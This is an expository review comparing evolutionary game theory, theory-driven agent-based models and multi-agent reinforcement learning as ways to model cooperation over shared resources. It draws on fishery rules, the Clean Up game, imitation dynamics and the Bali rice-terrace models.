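# Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning, Evolutionary Game Theory and Agent-Based Models of Social-Ecological Cooperation

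## Shared resources, social dilemmas and the question of how to model them

A social-ecological system consists of people and a natural resource that change each other. In a fishery, for example, each catch reduces the fish stock, and a smaller stock changes where, when and whether fishing is profitable. Economists, ecologists and computer scientists model these systems to learn when people who share a resource keep it productive and when they ruin it. The three competing approaches are evolutionary game theory, agent-based models whose rules come from theories of behaviour, and multi-agent reinforcement learning. Researchers who use them disagree about how much detail a model needs about the resource and the people who use it.

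*All CPRs Are Not Created Equal* (Blomquist, Schlager and Tang, 1991) reports that before 1960, fifteen fishers in Alanya, Turkey, worked fifteen good spots without contesting them. Severe conflict broke out after more fishers arrived, and the fishers took about fifteen years to work out a remedy. At the start of each season, they now meet in the coffeehouse and draw lots for the named spots. Each fisher moves one site east every day from September to January, then one site west every day after January, when the fish turn back. Those who drew blanks rotate in. People and fish therefore influence each other, since the rotation follows the direction of the migration and determines which fishers encounter the fish at each site.

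### Dilemmas, common pools and public goods

Sharing a resource often puts people in a social dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The usual example is a pasture, which Li, Liu and Tu (2026), in *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources*, trace to lectures William Forster Lloyd gave in 1833. A herder who adds an animal keeps the whole profit but bears only part of the damage to the grass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten herders share a pasture, and that an extra cow earns its owner 10 but does 30 worth of damage, shared equally by all ten. The owner gains 10 and loses 3, so adding the cow benefits the owner whatever the others do. But if all ten add a cow, each gains 10 and loses 30.

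Garrett Hardin made this outcome famous in 1968 as the tragedy of the commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that it is not inevitable. In *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, Ostrom (1999) cited field studies from all parts of the world in which local users of shared resources had devised their own effective arrangements for managing them, as well as cases where overuse continued. A useful model must therefore be able to produce both ruin and restraint.

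A common-pool resource is one that is hard to keep people from using and that each person's use reduces for others. The groundwater basins of southern California are an example, since water that one user pumps is gone for the rest. A public good is also hard to keep people from using, but one person's use leaves no less for others. Farmers who store irrigation water in a shared tank have to clear the silt from it regularly, or it stops working. The upkeep is a public good because a farmer who stays at home on clearing day still benefits from it, so each farmer is tempted to leave the work to others. Farmers may also be tempted to take too much of the water in the tank, which is a common-pool resource.

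### What fishers' own rules govern

Fishers who make their own rules tend to control where people fish rather than how much they catch. When Ostrom wrote, the standard advice for a threatened fishery was to estimate the best total catch and give each user a quota. Edella Schlager coded case studies of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 of which had rules about using their fishing ground. Ostrom reports that all 33 assigned fishers to fixed locations and none limited the quantity of fish. Nine also required fish to be of a certain size, seven rotated fishers among spots, seven opened spots only in a particular season, and four allotted them for a set period such as a day. An earlier tally by Blomquist and colleagues, which probably rests on many of the same cases, found that all 27 groups with rules had rules about space and none capped the catch.

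Wilson, Acheson and colleagues (1994) reached a similar result from the anthropological literature in *Chaos, complexity and community management of fisheries*. Ostrom reports that the 30 traditional fishing societies they studied regulated when and where people could fish, what gear they could use and the life stage at which they could take fish, but none regulated how much they could take.

Blomquist and colleagues attribute this to the fact that fish move and fishers cannot store them in the fishing ground. When catches fall, fishers cannot tell whether they took too many themselves, the migration shifted, or a fleet elsewhere is to blame. Under a quota, they would give something up for a benefit they may never see. But they know the layout of their own ground in detail. Blomquist and colleagues compare fisheries with irrigation systems and groundwater basins. Schlager, Blomquist and Tang,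 in *Mobile flows, storage, and self-organized institutions for governing common-pool resources*, compared the same three kinds of resource and found that users' rules vary with mobility and storage. Groundwater hardly moves and can be stored underground, and in six of the seven southern California basins that the 1991 paper covers, users did settle on rights to specific quantities. Irrigation falls in between. Among 37 irrigation systems for which Ostrom gives figures, 19 used fixed time slots.

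Wilson and colleagues offered a stronger explanation, that fish populations are probably chaotic, so nobody can control their numbers over the long run. Fogarty (1995), in *Chaos, complexity and community management of fisheries: an appraisal*, answered that there was little evidence of chaos in fish populations, and that a debate about policy tools means little without clear objectives. This criticism doesn't undermine the pattern in the rules, which doesn't depend on why fish numbers fluctuate. The pattern shows what fishers choose to regulate, but it is weaker evidence of whether the fish benefit. Thirteen of the 17 groups that had contests over good spots resolved them, while two of the four groups that set a minimum size for fish still saw their stocks decline.

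A model in which fishers decide only how many fish to take cannot represent the Alanya rotation or be used to study how fishers might arrive at such a rule. The model needs places, a calendar and fish that move. *Beyond the Matrix* (Hertz, Koster and colleagues, 2024) uses the field finding as a reason to build models with more space and time in them. The finding is not by itself a reason to prefer agents that learn, since a modeller can also put places and seasons into a simulation whose agents follow fixed rules.

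### Clean Up, a virtual commons

Much of the debate about learning agents concerns a small computer game called Clean Up. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) described an early version. The details below come from *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), in which both people and artificial agents played the game.

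Five players move around a map of 23 by 16 squares, with an orchard in one part and a river in another. They score points by collecting apples. Pollution builds up in the river, and the more of the river it fills, the more slowly the apples regrow. Any player can remove pollution with a cleaning tool, but has to walk to the river to do it and cannot pick apples meanwhile. Players can also give up points to deduct points from one another. The orchard's growth rate is a public good, since a clean river speeds it up for everybody, including those who never clean. The apples are more like a common-pool resource, because an apple eaten by one player is no longer available to the others.

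The probability that an apple regrows at time step $t$ is

$$p_t = p_0 \times \frac{H_d - F_t}{H_d - H_a}$$

where $p_0$ is the base probability, $F_t$ is the fraction of the river that is polluted, $H_d$ is the cut-off at which growth stops, and $H_a$ is the pollution level up to which growth runs at its full rate. For the artificial agents, Hughes and colleagues set $p_0$ to 0.03, $H_d$ to 0.32 and $H_a$ to zero. Beside a spotless river the probability is then 0.03. At 16% pollution it is 0.03 × (0.32 − 0.16) / 0.32, or 0.015, and from 32% upwards it is zero. If the pollution held steady, a picked apple would come back after about 33 steps on average with a clean river, and after about 67 steps at 16%.

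New pollution appears with probability 0.5 on each step until the river reaches the cut-off, and then stops. If nobody cleans the river, pollution therefore rises to the level where no apples grow and stays there. Every training episode for the artificial agents starts with a saturated river and an empty orchard. An agent that knows nothing about the game gets no apples until one of the five players has cleaned, and the apples may then go to a player who did not clean.

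### From the river to a two-by-two table

Game theorists usually write a social dilemma as a table of payoffs, and Clean Up reduces easily to one. Hertz and colleagues give two players a choice between "clean" (cooperate) and "eat" (defect). For five players, the table can set one player's choice against that of the other four. The figures here are the average numbers of apples people ate in the 2025 experiment. Hughes and colleagues counted a player as a cleaner in any episode where they cleaned for at least about 76 steps, and as an eater otherwise.

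| | The other four clean | The other four eat |
|---|---|---|
| **One player cleans** | 372 | 150 |
| **One player eats** | 466 | 110 |

People played with faster regrowth, a higher cut-off and longer episodes than the artificial agents, so these numbers do not follow from the settings above. There is still a conflict between individual and collective interest, because everyone does better when all clean (372) than when all eat (110), but a lone eater among cleaners does best (466).

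In the bottom right of the table, a player whose companions all eat gets more by cleaning (150) than by joining them (110). In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a player does better by defecting whatever the others do. The payoffs here match the game of Chicken, in which each player would like the other to give way but the worst outcome comes when neither does. The definition of a social dilemma that Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2018 covers both games. It requires that players get more from full cooperation than from full defection or from being the only cooperator. It also requires at least one of greed, where exploiting cooperators beats cooperating with them, and fear, where defecting along with everyone else beats being exploited. Hertz and colleagues describe Clean Up as a game of both greed and fear, but the measured payoffs support only greed. These payoffs are also averages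 over players who chose for themselves when to clean, so they do not show exactly what a given player would have gained by switching.

Payoff tables are popular because researchers in different countries can run the same one, change the dilemma by changing a number, and use theory to find the best reply to any choice. But the tables leave out everything that happens between the choice and the payoff. For example, a group of five who all clean part of the time occupies a single cell, at the top left. In the game, they might all eat until the orchard is bare and then all walk to the river at once, which is fair but wasteful. They might instead stagger their trips so that someone is always cleaning while the rest eat, or each look after a stretch of the river. Fishers' rules are mostly about differences of this kind, which the table doesn't show.

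A payoff table also leaves out the state of the resource. It gives "clean" a single value, although cleaning a saturated river can restart the orchard and cleaning a spotless one achieves nothing. It leaves out the skill a player needs to find the way to the river and aim the tool before a decision to cooperate can take effect. The table also has both players choose at the same moment, whereas in the game a player can watch someone leave the river and then decide to take over. Modelling a fishery as a payoff table assumes that it is what Hertz and colleagues, borrowing a distinction from L. J. Savage, call a small world, where people can look ahead and plan, rather than a large world, where they have to explore.

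### Three approaches, and the argument for learning agents

Evolutionary game theory describes a population in which each member follows a strategy, such as "clean" or "eat", and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. The usual interpretation is payoff-biased imitation, in which people are more likely to copy another person's strategy the more its payoff exceeds their own.

In a theory-driven agent-based model, the modeller writes each agent's rules of behaviour from theory or field data, then runs many agents in a simulated environment and observes the collective behaviour that results.

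In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents share a simulated world, formally called a Markov game. The modeller specifies the world and what earns reward in it, and each agent learns by trial and error how to earn more.

Hughes and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, a company that develops learning agents, open their 2025 paper with an argument for the third approach. It turns on two properties that a model may or may not have. One is spatio-temporal complexity, the extent to which outcomes depend on where, when and in what order agents act. The other is individual practice, meaning improvement in what one agent can do that comes from its own repeated attempts. Set out as premises, the argument runs:

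1. Evolutionary game theory usually lacks a formal environment. Payoffs follow directly from who plays which strategy, so a modeller has no river or orchard to make more complex.
2. Evolutionary game theory also lacks any process that resembles individual trial and error. Strategies become more or less common in the population, but no individual gets better at carrying one out.
3. Theory-driven agents can operate in settings with a great deal of spatio-temporal complexity, and some of them learn. They tend to scale less well than MARL, however, both in how complex their behaviour can become and in how complex an environment they can handle.
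4. MARL has both properties. It works in complex environments, and its agents improve through practice.

These premises would imply that MARL is the best method for studying cooperation in systems like fisheries. The strongest version of the claim is that only learning agents can represent both complex environments and individual practice.

According to Hughes and colleagues, MARL has this advantage in scale because the modeller attaches rewards to physical events, such as eating an apple, rather than to combinations of strategies, and so does not need to know in advance which strategies exist or what reward each yields. In a recent example, *Emergence of agriculture in an artificial society of reinforcement learning agents* (Hamon, Sánchez-Fibla and colleagues, 2026), agents could carry seeds and water, harvest plants and protect them, and earned reward mainly by eating. The model had no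 rule for farming, but when wild food was scarce and the agents gave enough weight to future reward, small groups began to water the most nourishing plant and clear the weeds around it, and they moved about much less.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that self-interested agents with no prior knowledge do not learn to cooperate in social dilemmas unless the modeller changes something, for instance by adding an intrinsic reward. This is a term in an agent's reward that represents an inner motive, such as a dislike of inequality. A MARL modeller who adds one is also building a theory of behaviour into the agents, but by specifying their motives rather than their actions.

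The premises also differ in how firm they are. The premise about environments is qualified by "usually", so an occasional evolutionary model with a changing resource would not refute it, but a whole literature of such models would. The premise about theory-driven agents is a matter of degree, and it includes the concession that some of them already combine a complex setting with learning. If that concession is right, the word "only" in the strong version is already doubtful, and the remaining questions are how far each method scales and with what drawbacks.

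## Evolutionary game theory: strategies that spread by imitation

Evolutionary game theory began as a way to explain animal behaviour. More than fifty years ago, John Maynard Smith and George Price asked why animals often fight with restraint (García and Traulsen, 2025, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*). They compared several ways of fighting and showed that once a restrained one is common, mutants that fight differently may be unable to spread. In biological models, a strategy spreads because animals that use it leave more offspring. In models of people, it usually spreads because others copy it, and the mathematics is nearly the same.

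### The model step by step

The modeller begins with a population, a fixed list of strategies and a rule that gives each strategy a payoff. A simulation then runs as follows:

1. Each person starts with one strategy from the list.
2. People play the game in randomly drawn groups and collect payoffs.
3. The simulation picks one person at random, then a second person for the first to compare with.
4. The first person may then copy the second's strategy, by payoff-biased imitation.
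5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat many times. In many models, the person in step 4 occasionally switches to a random strategy from the list instead.

The most common formula for the copying probability is the Fermi rule:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-b(\pi_{\text{other}} - \pi_{\text{own}})}}$$

$\pi_{\text{own}}$ and $\pi_{\text{other}}$ are the two payoffs, and $b$ is the strength of selection, which sets how strongly people respond to the difference between the payoffs. When $b$ is zero, people copy with probability one half. When $b$ is very large, they almost always copy someone who did better and almost never copy someone who did worse. At values in between, they sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake. The formula comes from statistical mechanics, so *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006) treats the randomness in copying as a temperature.

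### A public goods game

Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, describe the standard game for groups. Each cooperator pays $c$ into a common pool, and defectors pay nothing. The game multiplies the pool by $r$ and divides it equally among all $n$ group members, including defectors.

Suppose groups have five members, the cost is 1 and the multiplier is 3. If all five cooperate, each earns 2, and if nobody does, each earns 0. But a cooperator gets back only 3/5, or 0.6, of their own contribution, so they lose 0.4 by cooperating, whatever the others do. Within a mixed group, defectors earn 1 more than cooperators, because everyone receives the same share and only the cooperators contributed. Across the population the gap is 0.4, because a cooperator's group always includes their own contribution, which raises each member's share by 0.6.

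With $b = 5$, a cooperator who meets a defector copies the defector with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88, and a defector who meets a cooperator copies the cooperator with probability 0.12. Cooperation therefore declines, although people still switch in both directions.

In a very large population these random switches average out, and an equation can replace the simulation. The replicator equation gives the rate at which the share $x$ of cooperators changes:

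$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 - x)(\pi_C - \pi_D)$$

Here $\pi_C$ and $\pi_D$ are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors. The factor $x(1-x)$ makes change slow when either strategy is rare, because few people then meet anyone using the other strategy. With more than two strategies, each strategy's share grows in proportion to both its current size and its payoff advantage over the population average.

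In the example, $\pi_C - \pi_D$ is always −0.4, and cooperation falls from 90% to 10% in $2\ln 9 / 0.4 \approx 11$ time units. The average payoff falls from 1.8 to 0.2 over the same period, even though the strategy that spreads always has the higher payoff.

### Which copying rules give the replicator equation

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005) showed in *Coevolutionary Dynamics* that a linear copying rule leads exactly to the replicator equation as the population becomes infinitely large. Under this rule, the copying probability is one half plus an amount proportional to the payoff difference. The Fermi rule does not lead exactly to the same equation.

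Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, proved the same for a rule that may be closer to everyday imitation. People compare payoffs from a single round and copy only someone who did better, with probability equal to the payoff difference divided by the largest possible difference. Luck affects a single round, since a cooperator in a good group can out-earn a defector in a bad one. This luck averages out because the rule is linear, so the expected effect of imitation depends only on the difference in average payoffs. In the example, the largest possible difference is 2.8, between a defector among four cooperators (2.4) and a lone cooperator (−0.4). Dividing by it slows the change by a factor of 2.8, so the fall from 90% to 10% takes about 31 rounds if each person gets an average of one chance per round to reconsider.

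For the Fermi rule, Hauert and McAvoy give the large-population equation as

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1 - x)\tanh\left(\frac{b}{2}(\pi_C - \pi_D)\right)$$

When $z$ is small, $\tanh(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so the equation reduces to the replicator equation with a different unit of time. In this case, called weak selection, payoff differences barely affect copying. At $b = 5$ selection is no longer weak, and the fall takes 5.8 rounds instead of the 4.4 that the weak-selection formula predicts. The outcome is still the same, because $\tanh$ always has the same sign as the payoff difference.

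With two strategies in one population, the choice between these rules affects only the speed of change. It can matter more when two populations adapt to each other. Traulsen and colleagues studied such a game between males and females, in which each side's best strategy depends on what the other side does. Very large populations cycle forever under their linear copying rule, but settle into a stable mix under the Moran process, where individuals reproduce in proportion to their payoff relative to the average.

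### How the strength of selection alters results

Modellers often assume weak selection because it makes the algebra easier. For games with two strategies, however, *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) points out that the Fermi rule has simple solutions at any strength of selection. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, asked whether weak-selection results still hold when selection is stronger. In infinite populations they do, because the strength of selection only changes the speed of evolution. In finite populations, the ranking of strategies by how common they are can change. In a public goods game where some cooperators also pay to fine defectors, weak selection made these punishers the most common type, but moderate selection favoured defectors. Wu and colleagues then drew payoffs at random for games with three strategies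 and found that the ranking changed at least once in about a quarter of them. The proportion rose quickly as they added strategies.

In *Evolution of boundedly rational learning in games*, Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2025) let two players differ in their strength of selection, $b$. Each player compares its payoff with what its other strategy would have earned against the same opponent, and switches according to the Fermi rule, without copying anyone. If defecting always earns 0.4 more than cooperating, as in the public goods example, their formula implies that both players defect in 25% of rounds when $b$ is 0 for both and in about 78% when it is 5. Players who are more sensitive to payoffs choose the selfish option more often, which leaves both of them worse off.

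The result is different in the snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Chicken. The Max Planck Society's *When noisy decision-making becomes a strategic advantage* gives the example of a shared office kitchen. Someone who cares little about the mess cleans less often, so more sensitive colleagues clean instead. In one game that Couto and colleagues analysed, a player with $b = 5$ earned 0.86 on average against a player with $b = 15$, who earned 0.52. When the researchers let the strength of selection evolve in this game, it rose to about 5.6 and then stopped.

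The payoffs in Clean Up also fit Chicken, so a model of Clean Up in which all agents are equally sensitive to payoffs could miss one reason why some players do most of the cleaning. Couto and colleagues also show that evolutionary game theory can model individuals who adjust their own behaviour without copying others. But their players already know the payoff each alternative would have given and can carry it out perfectly, so they improve their choice of strategy, not their skill.

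### What can stop the decline of cooperation

Several known mechanisms can sustain cooperation under imitation. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells*, a review in cancer biology, summarises a list by the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak. With direct reciprocity, the same people meet repeatedly and can return help or withhold it. With reputation, people who help are more likely to receive help from others later. Population structure lets cooperators form clusters, where they benefit mainly one another and can outperform defectors. The list also includes kinship and competition between groups.

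The outcome can also depend on how payoffs change with the number of contributors. In the example above, each contribution adds the same amount to the pool however many people contribute. Hauert and McAvoy argue that real public goods, including fisheries management, rarely work like this. Suppose instead that the multiplier rises evenly from 2 with one contributor to 4 with five. Their formula then gives a tipping point at 75% cooperators, so a population that starts at 80% moves to full cooperation, and one that starts at 70% ends with none. If returns fall steeply enough as more people contribute, cooperators and defectors coexist, as they would in a game of Chicken.

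Whether a strategy survives also depends on how people choose what to copy. Under the standard replicator equation, a strategy that always has a lower payoff than another dies out. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) proves that such a strategy can survive if people also tend to copy rare strategies, or common ones. The collapse of cooperation in the simple model therefore depends on the assumption that people respond only to payoffs.

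### What people need to know in order to imitate

Payoff-biased imitation requires people to see both what others do and what they earn. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as often unrealistic, because people can usually see others' actions but not necessarily their earnings, and some experiments suggest that people respond mainly to the actions. In a fishery, for instance, everyone can see where a boat is anchored, but its owner may not disclose the catch.

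Some rules need less information. In *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019), people need to know only which of two payoffs was higher, and for certain games the average result is still the replicator equation. This weakens the assumption about what people know but does not remove it.

Comparing payoffs also assumes that everyone measures success in the same way. A fisher who sells the catch and one who mainly wants to feed a family may have good reasons to fish differently, so neither would necessarily gain by copying the other. A modeller can add a motive such as dislike of inequality to the payoffs, but if some people feel it more strongly than others, one person's payoff is a poor guide to what someone else would gain from the same strategy.

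Imitation also cannot produce a strategy that nobody is using, so *Evolutionary games on graphs* calls it "non-innovative". Random switching can bring back a strategy that has died out, but only if it is on the modeller's list of possible strategies. In a standard imitation model, the Alanya fishers' rotation could spread only if the modeller had already put it on that list.

### The objection to hand-picked strategies

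García and Traulsen argue that the strategies modellers include can determine their results. They recommend including every strategy of the same complexity, stating what people in the model can observe and do, and tying the assumptions to findings about real behaviour.

One of García and Traulsen's examples extends the public goods game above, again with groups of five, a cost of 1 and a multiplier of 3. Players can also sit out for a fixed payoff of 1, or pay to punish others. The original version has four strategies: cooperate, cooperate and punish defectors, defect, and sit out. This list is biased because two of its strategies cooperate and only one defects. It also excludes defectors who punish cooperators, although people have done this in experiments. They compared the list with two longer ones.

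| Strategies | Who can punish whom | Long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Only cooperators punish, and only defectors | High |
| 9 | Cooperators and defectors can punish either type; people who sit out neither punish nor face punishment | High, and the same as with 4 when selection is strong |
| 24 | Anyone can punish anyone | Collapses |

Cooperation survives under the list of nine, even though that list allows antisocial punishment. It collapses only when punishment also involves people who sit out. Whether it is reasonable to involve them depends on the situation. In a group hunt, for example, people who stayed at home probably could not see who was slacking, so it makes little sense to let them punish. The longer list raises the factual question of whether people who sit out can take part in punishment, which the list of four had settled implicitly.

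The effect is just as large in a model of reputation. Cooperation does well when all agents judge one another by the same fixed norm and choose only how to treat those with good or bad reputations, which gives four possible strategies. It collapses when agents can also adopt any of 16 norms for judging others, which raises the number of strategies to 64. Agents who behave alike but judge differently earn the same payoff, so no payoff difference keeps a useful norm common, and it can disappear by chance.

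Adding strategies that a model left out can also help cooperation. Song, Ogbo and colleagues (2026), in *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation*, studied a two-player game in which each player can first signal an intention to cooperate or stay silent. The signal is free and not binding. A strategy specifies whether to signal, what to do if the other player signals, and what to do if the other player stays silent, so there are eight possible strategies. *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025) had included only four of them.

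Defection still dominated with all eight strategies when any player could meet any other. When players sat on a grid and dealt only with their neighbours, including all eight roughly doubled the range in which cooperation was high. Song and colleagues measure the difficulty of the dilemma as the cost of helping divided by the net gain from mutual help. Cooperation stayed high up to a ratio of about 0.3 with the eight strategies, compared with 0.15 with the four. At those limits, helping cost about 23% and 13% of the benefit it gave.

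The most important addition was a strategy they call suspicious cooperation. Such a player never signals, cooperates with others who stay silent, and defects against anyone who signals. It looks like an unpromising way to sustain cooperation, and a modeller might easily leave it out. In mild dilemmas it takes part in a cycle:

- Suspicious cooperators exploit unconditional cooperators, who always signal, and replace them.
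- Unconditional defectors exploit the suspicious cooperators.
- Players who signal and cooperate only with others who signal then displace the defectors.
- Unconditional cooperators replace these players in turn, because they avoid a small cost that the model charges for conditional reasoning.

No strategy takes over permanently, and cooperators repeatedly recover after defectors spread. Completing the list of strategies lowered cooperation in García and Traulsen's examples but raised it here. The direction of the effect therefore can't be predicted, and a modeller can't correct for an incomplete list by assuming that it overstates cooperation.

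The main defence of short lists is that they permit proofs. According to *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, researchers often restrict the strategies to keep the mathematics manageable, and can then often describe the dynamics completely. For example, one line of algebra shows where the 75% tipping point above lies and how it would move if the returns changed. A simulation gives results only for the settings that someone has run. García and Traulsen partly accept this defence. They do not call small models inappropriate, but want modellers to check them against an unbiased list. They suggest using a computer to find which strategies in the full list matter, then analysing those few by hand.

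This works only if someone can list every possible strategy. Song and colleagues note that their list of eight is complete only for a game with one yes-or-no signal, no misunderstandings and no memory. Nobody could write such a list for Clean Up, where a strategy includes when to leave the orchard and which part of the river to clean. García and Traulsen see this as a good reason to use reinforcement learning, which doesn't need a list. They add, however, that its results often depend on tuning settings unrelated to the situation under study.

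They also doubt that modelling how agents move will necessarily reveal much about cooperation. Their example is a simple theory of how foraging animals divide themselves among patches of food. The theory ignores movement and differences between individuals, and predicts that the animals will spread out so that each gets an equal share. Biologists have confirmed this prediction in controlled experiments with fish and in long-term observations of wild fish populations.

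## Agent-based models: behaviour written from theory

A theory-driven agent-based model replaces the imitation model's list of strategies with a simulated resource, agents with their own attributes, and a rule that determines an agent's actions from what it perceives.

A simulated fishery, for example, might have a map on which fish breed and move, and fishers who differ in savings, knowledge or trust. At each time step every fisher observes part of the map, applies the rule and acts, and the program then updates the fish stock.

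### From a theory to a rule

The rule for how agents behave is hard to write. According to Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Putting humans into the equations* (2016), the social sciences have many theories of behaviour, but they are scattered across disciplines, often cover only one aspect of a decision, and often don't specify what causes what. To help with this, Maja Schlüter and colleagues published a framework called MoHuB (Modelling Human Behaviour) in 2017. It divides a decision into elements that a modeller must specify: what the person perceives, how they evaluate it, their current state, the options they think they have, how they select one, and the resulting behaviour, which may change their surroundings. The team used it to describe six fishers, each based on a different theory.

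| Theory | How the fisher decides |
|---|---|
| Rational actor | Calculates the net benefit, with perfect knowledge of fish, costs, prices and everyone else's behaviour |
| Bounded rationality | Tries to do as well as possible with the knowledge actually available |
| Planned behaviour | Considers their own attitude, how much control they think they have, and whether other fishers approve |
| Habit | Fishes in the same way as long as the returns meet their needs |
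| Descriptive norm | Watches where and how others fish to identify the dominant behaviour |
| Prospect theory | Tries to gain as much as possible, but according to their attitude to risk |

The same fish stock could survive under one theory and collapse under another. If catches start to fall, habitual fishers change nothing until their returns no longer meet their needs, and fishers who follow a norm may wait for one another. The framework makes such differences visible, but it doesn't show which theory suits a particular fishery. In *Formalising theories of human decision-making for agent-based modelling of social-ecological systems*, Schwarz, Dressler and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the framework, still describe choosing and formalising a theory as challenging.

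### A rule for the river and orchard

One well-supported theory is conditional cooperation, which holds that many people cooperate if enough others do. For the river and orchard of Clean Up, a modeller could write it like this:

```
Each agent has:
    tolerance    the pollution level it will put up with
    condition    how many others it must have seen cleaning

At every time step:
    pollution = fraction of the river that is polluted
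    cleaners  = number of other players seen cleaning
                in the last 100 steps

    if pollution > tolerance and cleaners >= condition:
        go to the nearest polluted square and clean it
    else:
        go to the nearest apple and eat it
```

Suppose the river starts out saturated, all five agents can see it, and their conditions are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The agent with condition 0 starts cleaning. The agent with condition 1 sees this and joins in, which brings in the next, until all five are cleaning. Now raise the second agent's condition from 1 to 2. The first agent still cleans, but the other four never join because each needs to see at least two cleaners. The average condition has risen only from 2 to 2.2, but the number of cleaners has fallen from five to one. A model in which every agent has the average attributes would miss this difference.

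To implement the line "go to the nearest polluted square and clean it", the modeller also has to program the route and the use of the cleaning tool, so these agents are competent from the start and never improve. The method does not require this, since some agent-based models, including one of the Maine lobster fishery, have agents that learn.

### Rice, water and pests in Bali

The best-known agent-based model of a shared resource concerns rice farming in Bali, where farmers manage irrigation through local associations called subaks. As Galesic explains in *Evolving Centralized Institutions from the Bottom Up*, there may not be enough water if all the farmers plant at the same time, but if they stagger their planting, pests can move from field to field and always find food. Planting together starves the pests because all the fields then lie fallow at once. Lansing and Miller (2004), in *Cooperation,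 Games, and Ecological Feedback*, cite field data in which pests destroyed about 1% of the crop when farmers synchronised their harvests and more than 50% under continual cropping.

Lansing and Miller reduce the problem to a game between an upstream and a downstream farmer, who each choose one of two planting dates. If they plant on the same date, the upstream farmer gets a full harvest, set to 1, and the downstream farmer loses a fraction $\delta$ to water shortage. If they plant on different dates, each loses a fraction $\rho$ to pests. The upstream farmer always prefers planting on the same date, but the downstream farmer prefers it only if pests do more damage than the water shortage.

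With $\delta = 0.4$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the downstream farmer harvests 0.6 by planting at the same time as the upstream farmer and 0.7 by planting at a different time. The upstream farmer therefore wants to match dates, while the downstream farmer wants to avoid matching. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random, and the expected total harvest is 1.5. If pest losses $\rho$ rise to 0.5, the downstream farmer also prefers to match, so they can agree on a date and the total rises to 1.6. Worse pests can therefore increase the total harvest, although the downstream farmer's expected harvest falls from 0.65 to 0.6. The upstream farmer could achieve the same cooperation by giving up some water.

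A survey of 150 farmers in ten subaks supports this account of their incentives. Farmers in the upstream part of a subak worried roughly as much about pests as about water shortages, while those in the middle and downstream parts worried almost only about water.

The game has only two farmers and fixed losses. The anthropologist Stephen Lansing and the ecologist James Kremer had already built a far more detailed model in 1993, covering 172 subaks along two rivers. It simulates rainfall, river flow, irrigation, crop growth, and the breeding and spread of pests. Janssen and Anderies, in *Stylized Models to Analyze Robustness of Irrigation Systems*, illustrate how the model calculates the rice lost to water shortages. If a crop takes three months to grow and gets 100%, 90% and 50% of the water it needs in those months, the harvest is the average of these, or 80% of its potential, before any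 pest damage.

The behavioural rule is much simpler than the hydrology. At the end of each simulated year, every subak compares its harvest with those of its four closest neighbours. If any neighbour did better, the subak copies the planting schedule of the best one. The subaks started with random schedules and settled into a stable pattern within ten simulated years. Lansing and Miller report that this pattern matched the one farmers used under the island's water temples, where representatives of the subaks meet to agree on schedules. Predicted and actual yields had a correlation of about 0.90 across two harvests in 1989. This correlation is limited evidence for the copying rule, because yields also depend on rain, river flow and pests, which the model represents separately.

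Copying the most successful neighbour is payoff-biased imitation, the central mechanism of evolutionary game theory, so the approaches are not mutually exclusive. The Bali model differs from those in the previous section in that its payoffs come from simulated water and pests rather than from a table. *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that MARL can be viewed as a type of agent-based modelling in which agents learn their behaviour. Modellers can decide whether to include a detailed environment separately from how agents choose what to do.

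### What the patterns in the rice fields can confirm

Lansing, Thurner and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive self-organization of Bali's ancient rice terraces*, replaced the map of real rivers with a grid of 100 by 100 farms and four possible planting schedules. The harvest of farm $i$ is

$$H_i = H_0 - \frac{a}{0.1 + f_p} - b f_w$$

where $H_0$ is the harvest without losses, $f_p$ is the fraction of nearby farms on the same schedule, and $f_w$ is the fraction of all farms on that schedule. The weights $a$ and $b$ set how much damage pests and water shortages do.

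In one simulation $H_0$ was 5, $a$ was 0.5 and $b$ was 9.6. When schedules are random, about a quarter of a farm's neighbours and a quarter of the whole grid share its schedule, so its harvest is 5 − 1.43 − 2.4, or about 1.2. A farm in the middle of a large patch on one schedule harvests 5 − 0.45 − 2.4, or about 2.1, if the four schedules are still equally common overall. But if the whole grid adopted one schedule, the water term would rise to 9.6, almost twice $H_0$. The best arrangement is therefore a patchwork of schedules, and farmers who copied their most successful neighbour came close to it within about ten planting cycles.

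Lansing and colleagues compared the simulated patchwork with satellite images of six rice-growing regions. Both have many small patches and a few very large ones, and doubling the size roughly halves the number of patches at least that big. The similarity between farms also declines with distance in nearly the same way. The model reproduces these patterns only when $b$ is about 20 times $a$, the point where pests and water shortages balance. With other values, it produces a single uniform patch, many small ones, or four large blocks.

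One simple model matches both patterns, which is impressive, but nobody measured $a$ and $b$ in the fields. The ratio of 20 also depends on the constant 0.1 in the formula, and would be about 14 if the constant were 0.2. Lansing and colleagues acknowledge that similar distributions of patch sizes can arise for many reasons and also occur in wild vegetation.

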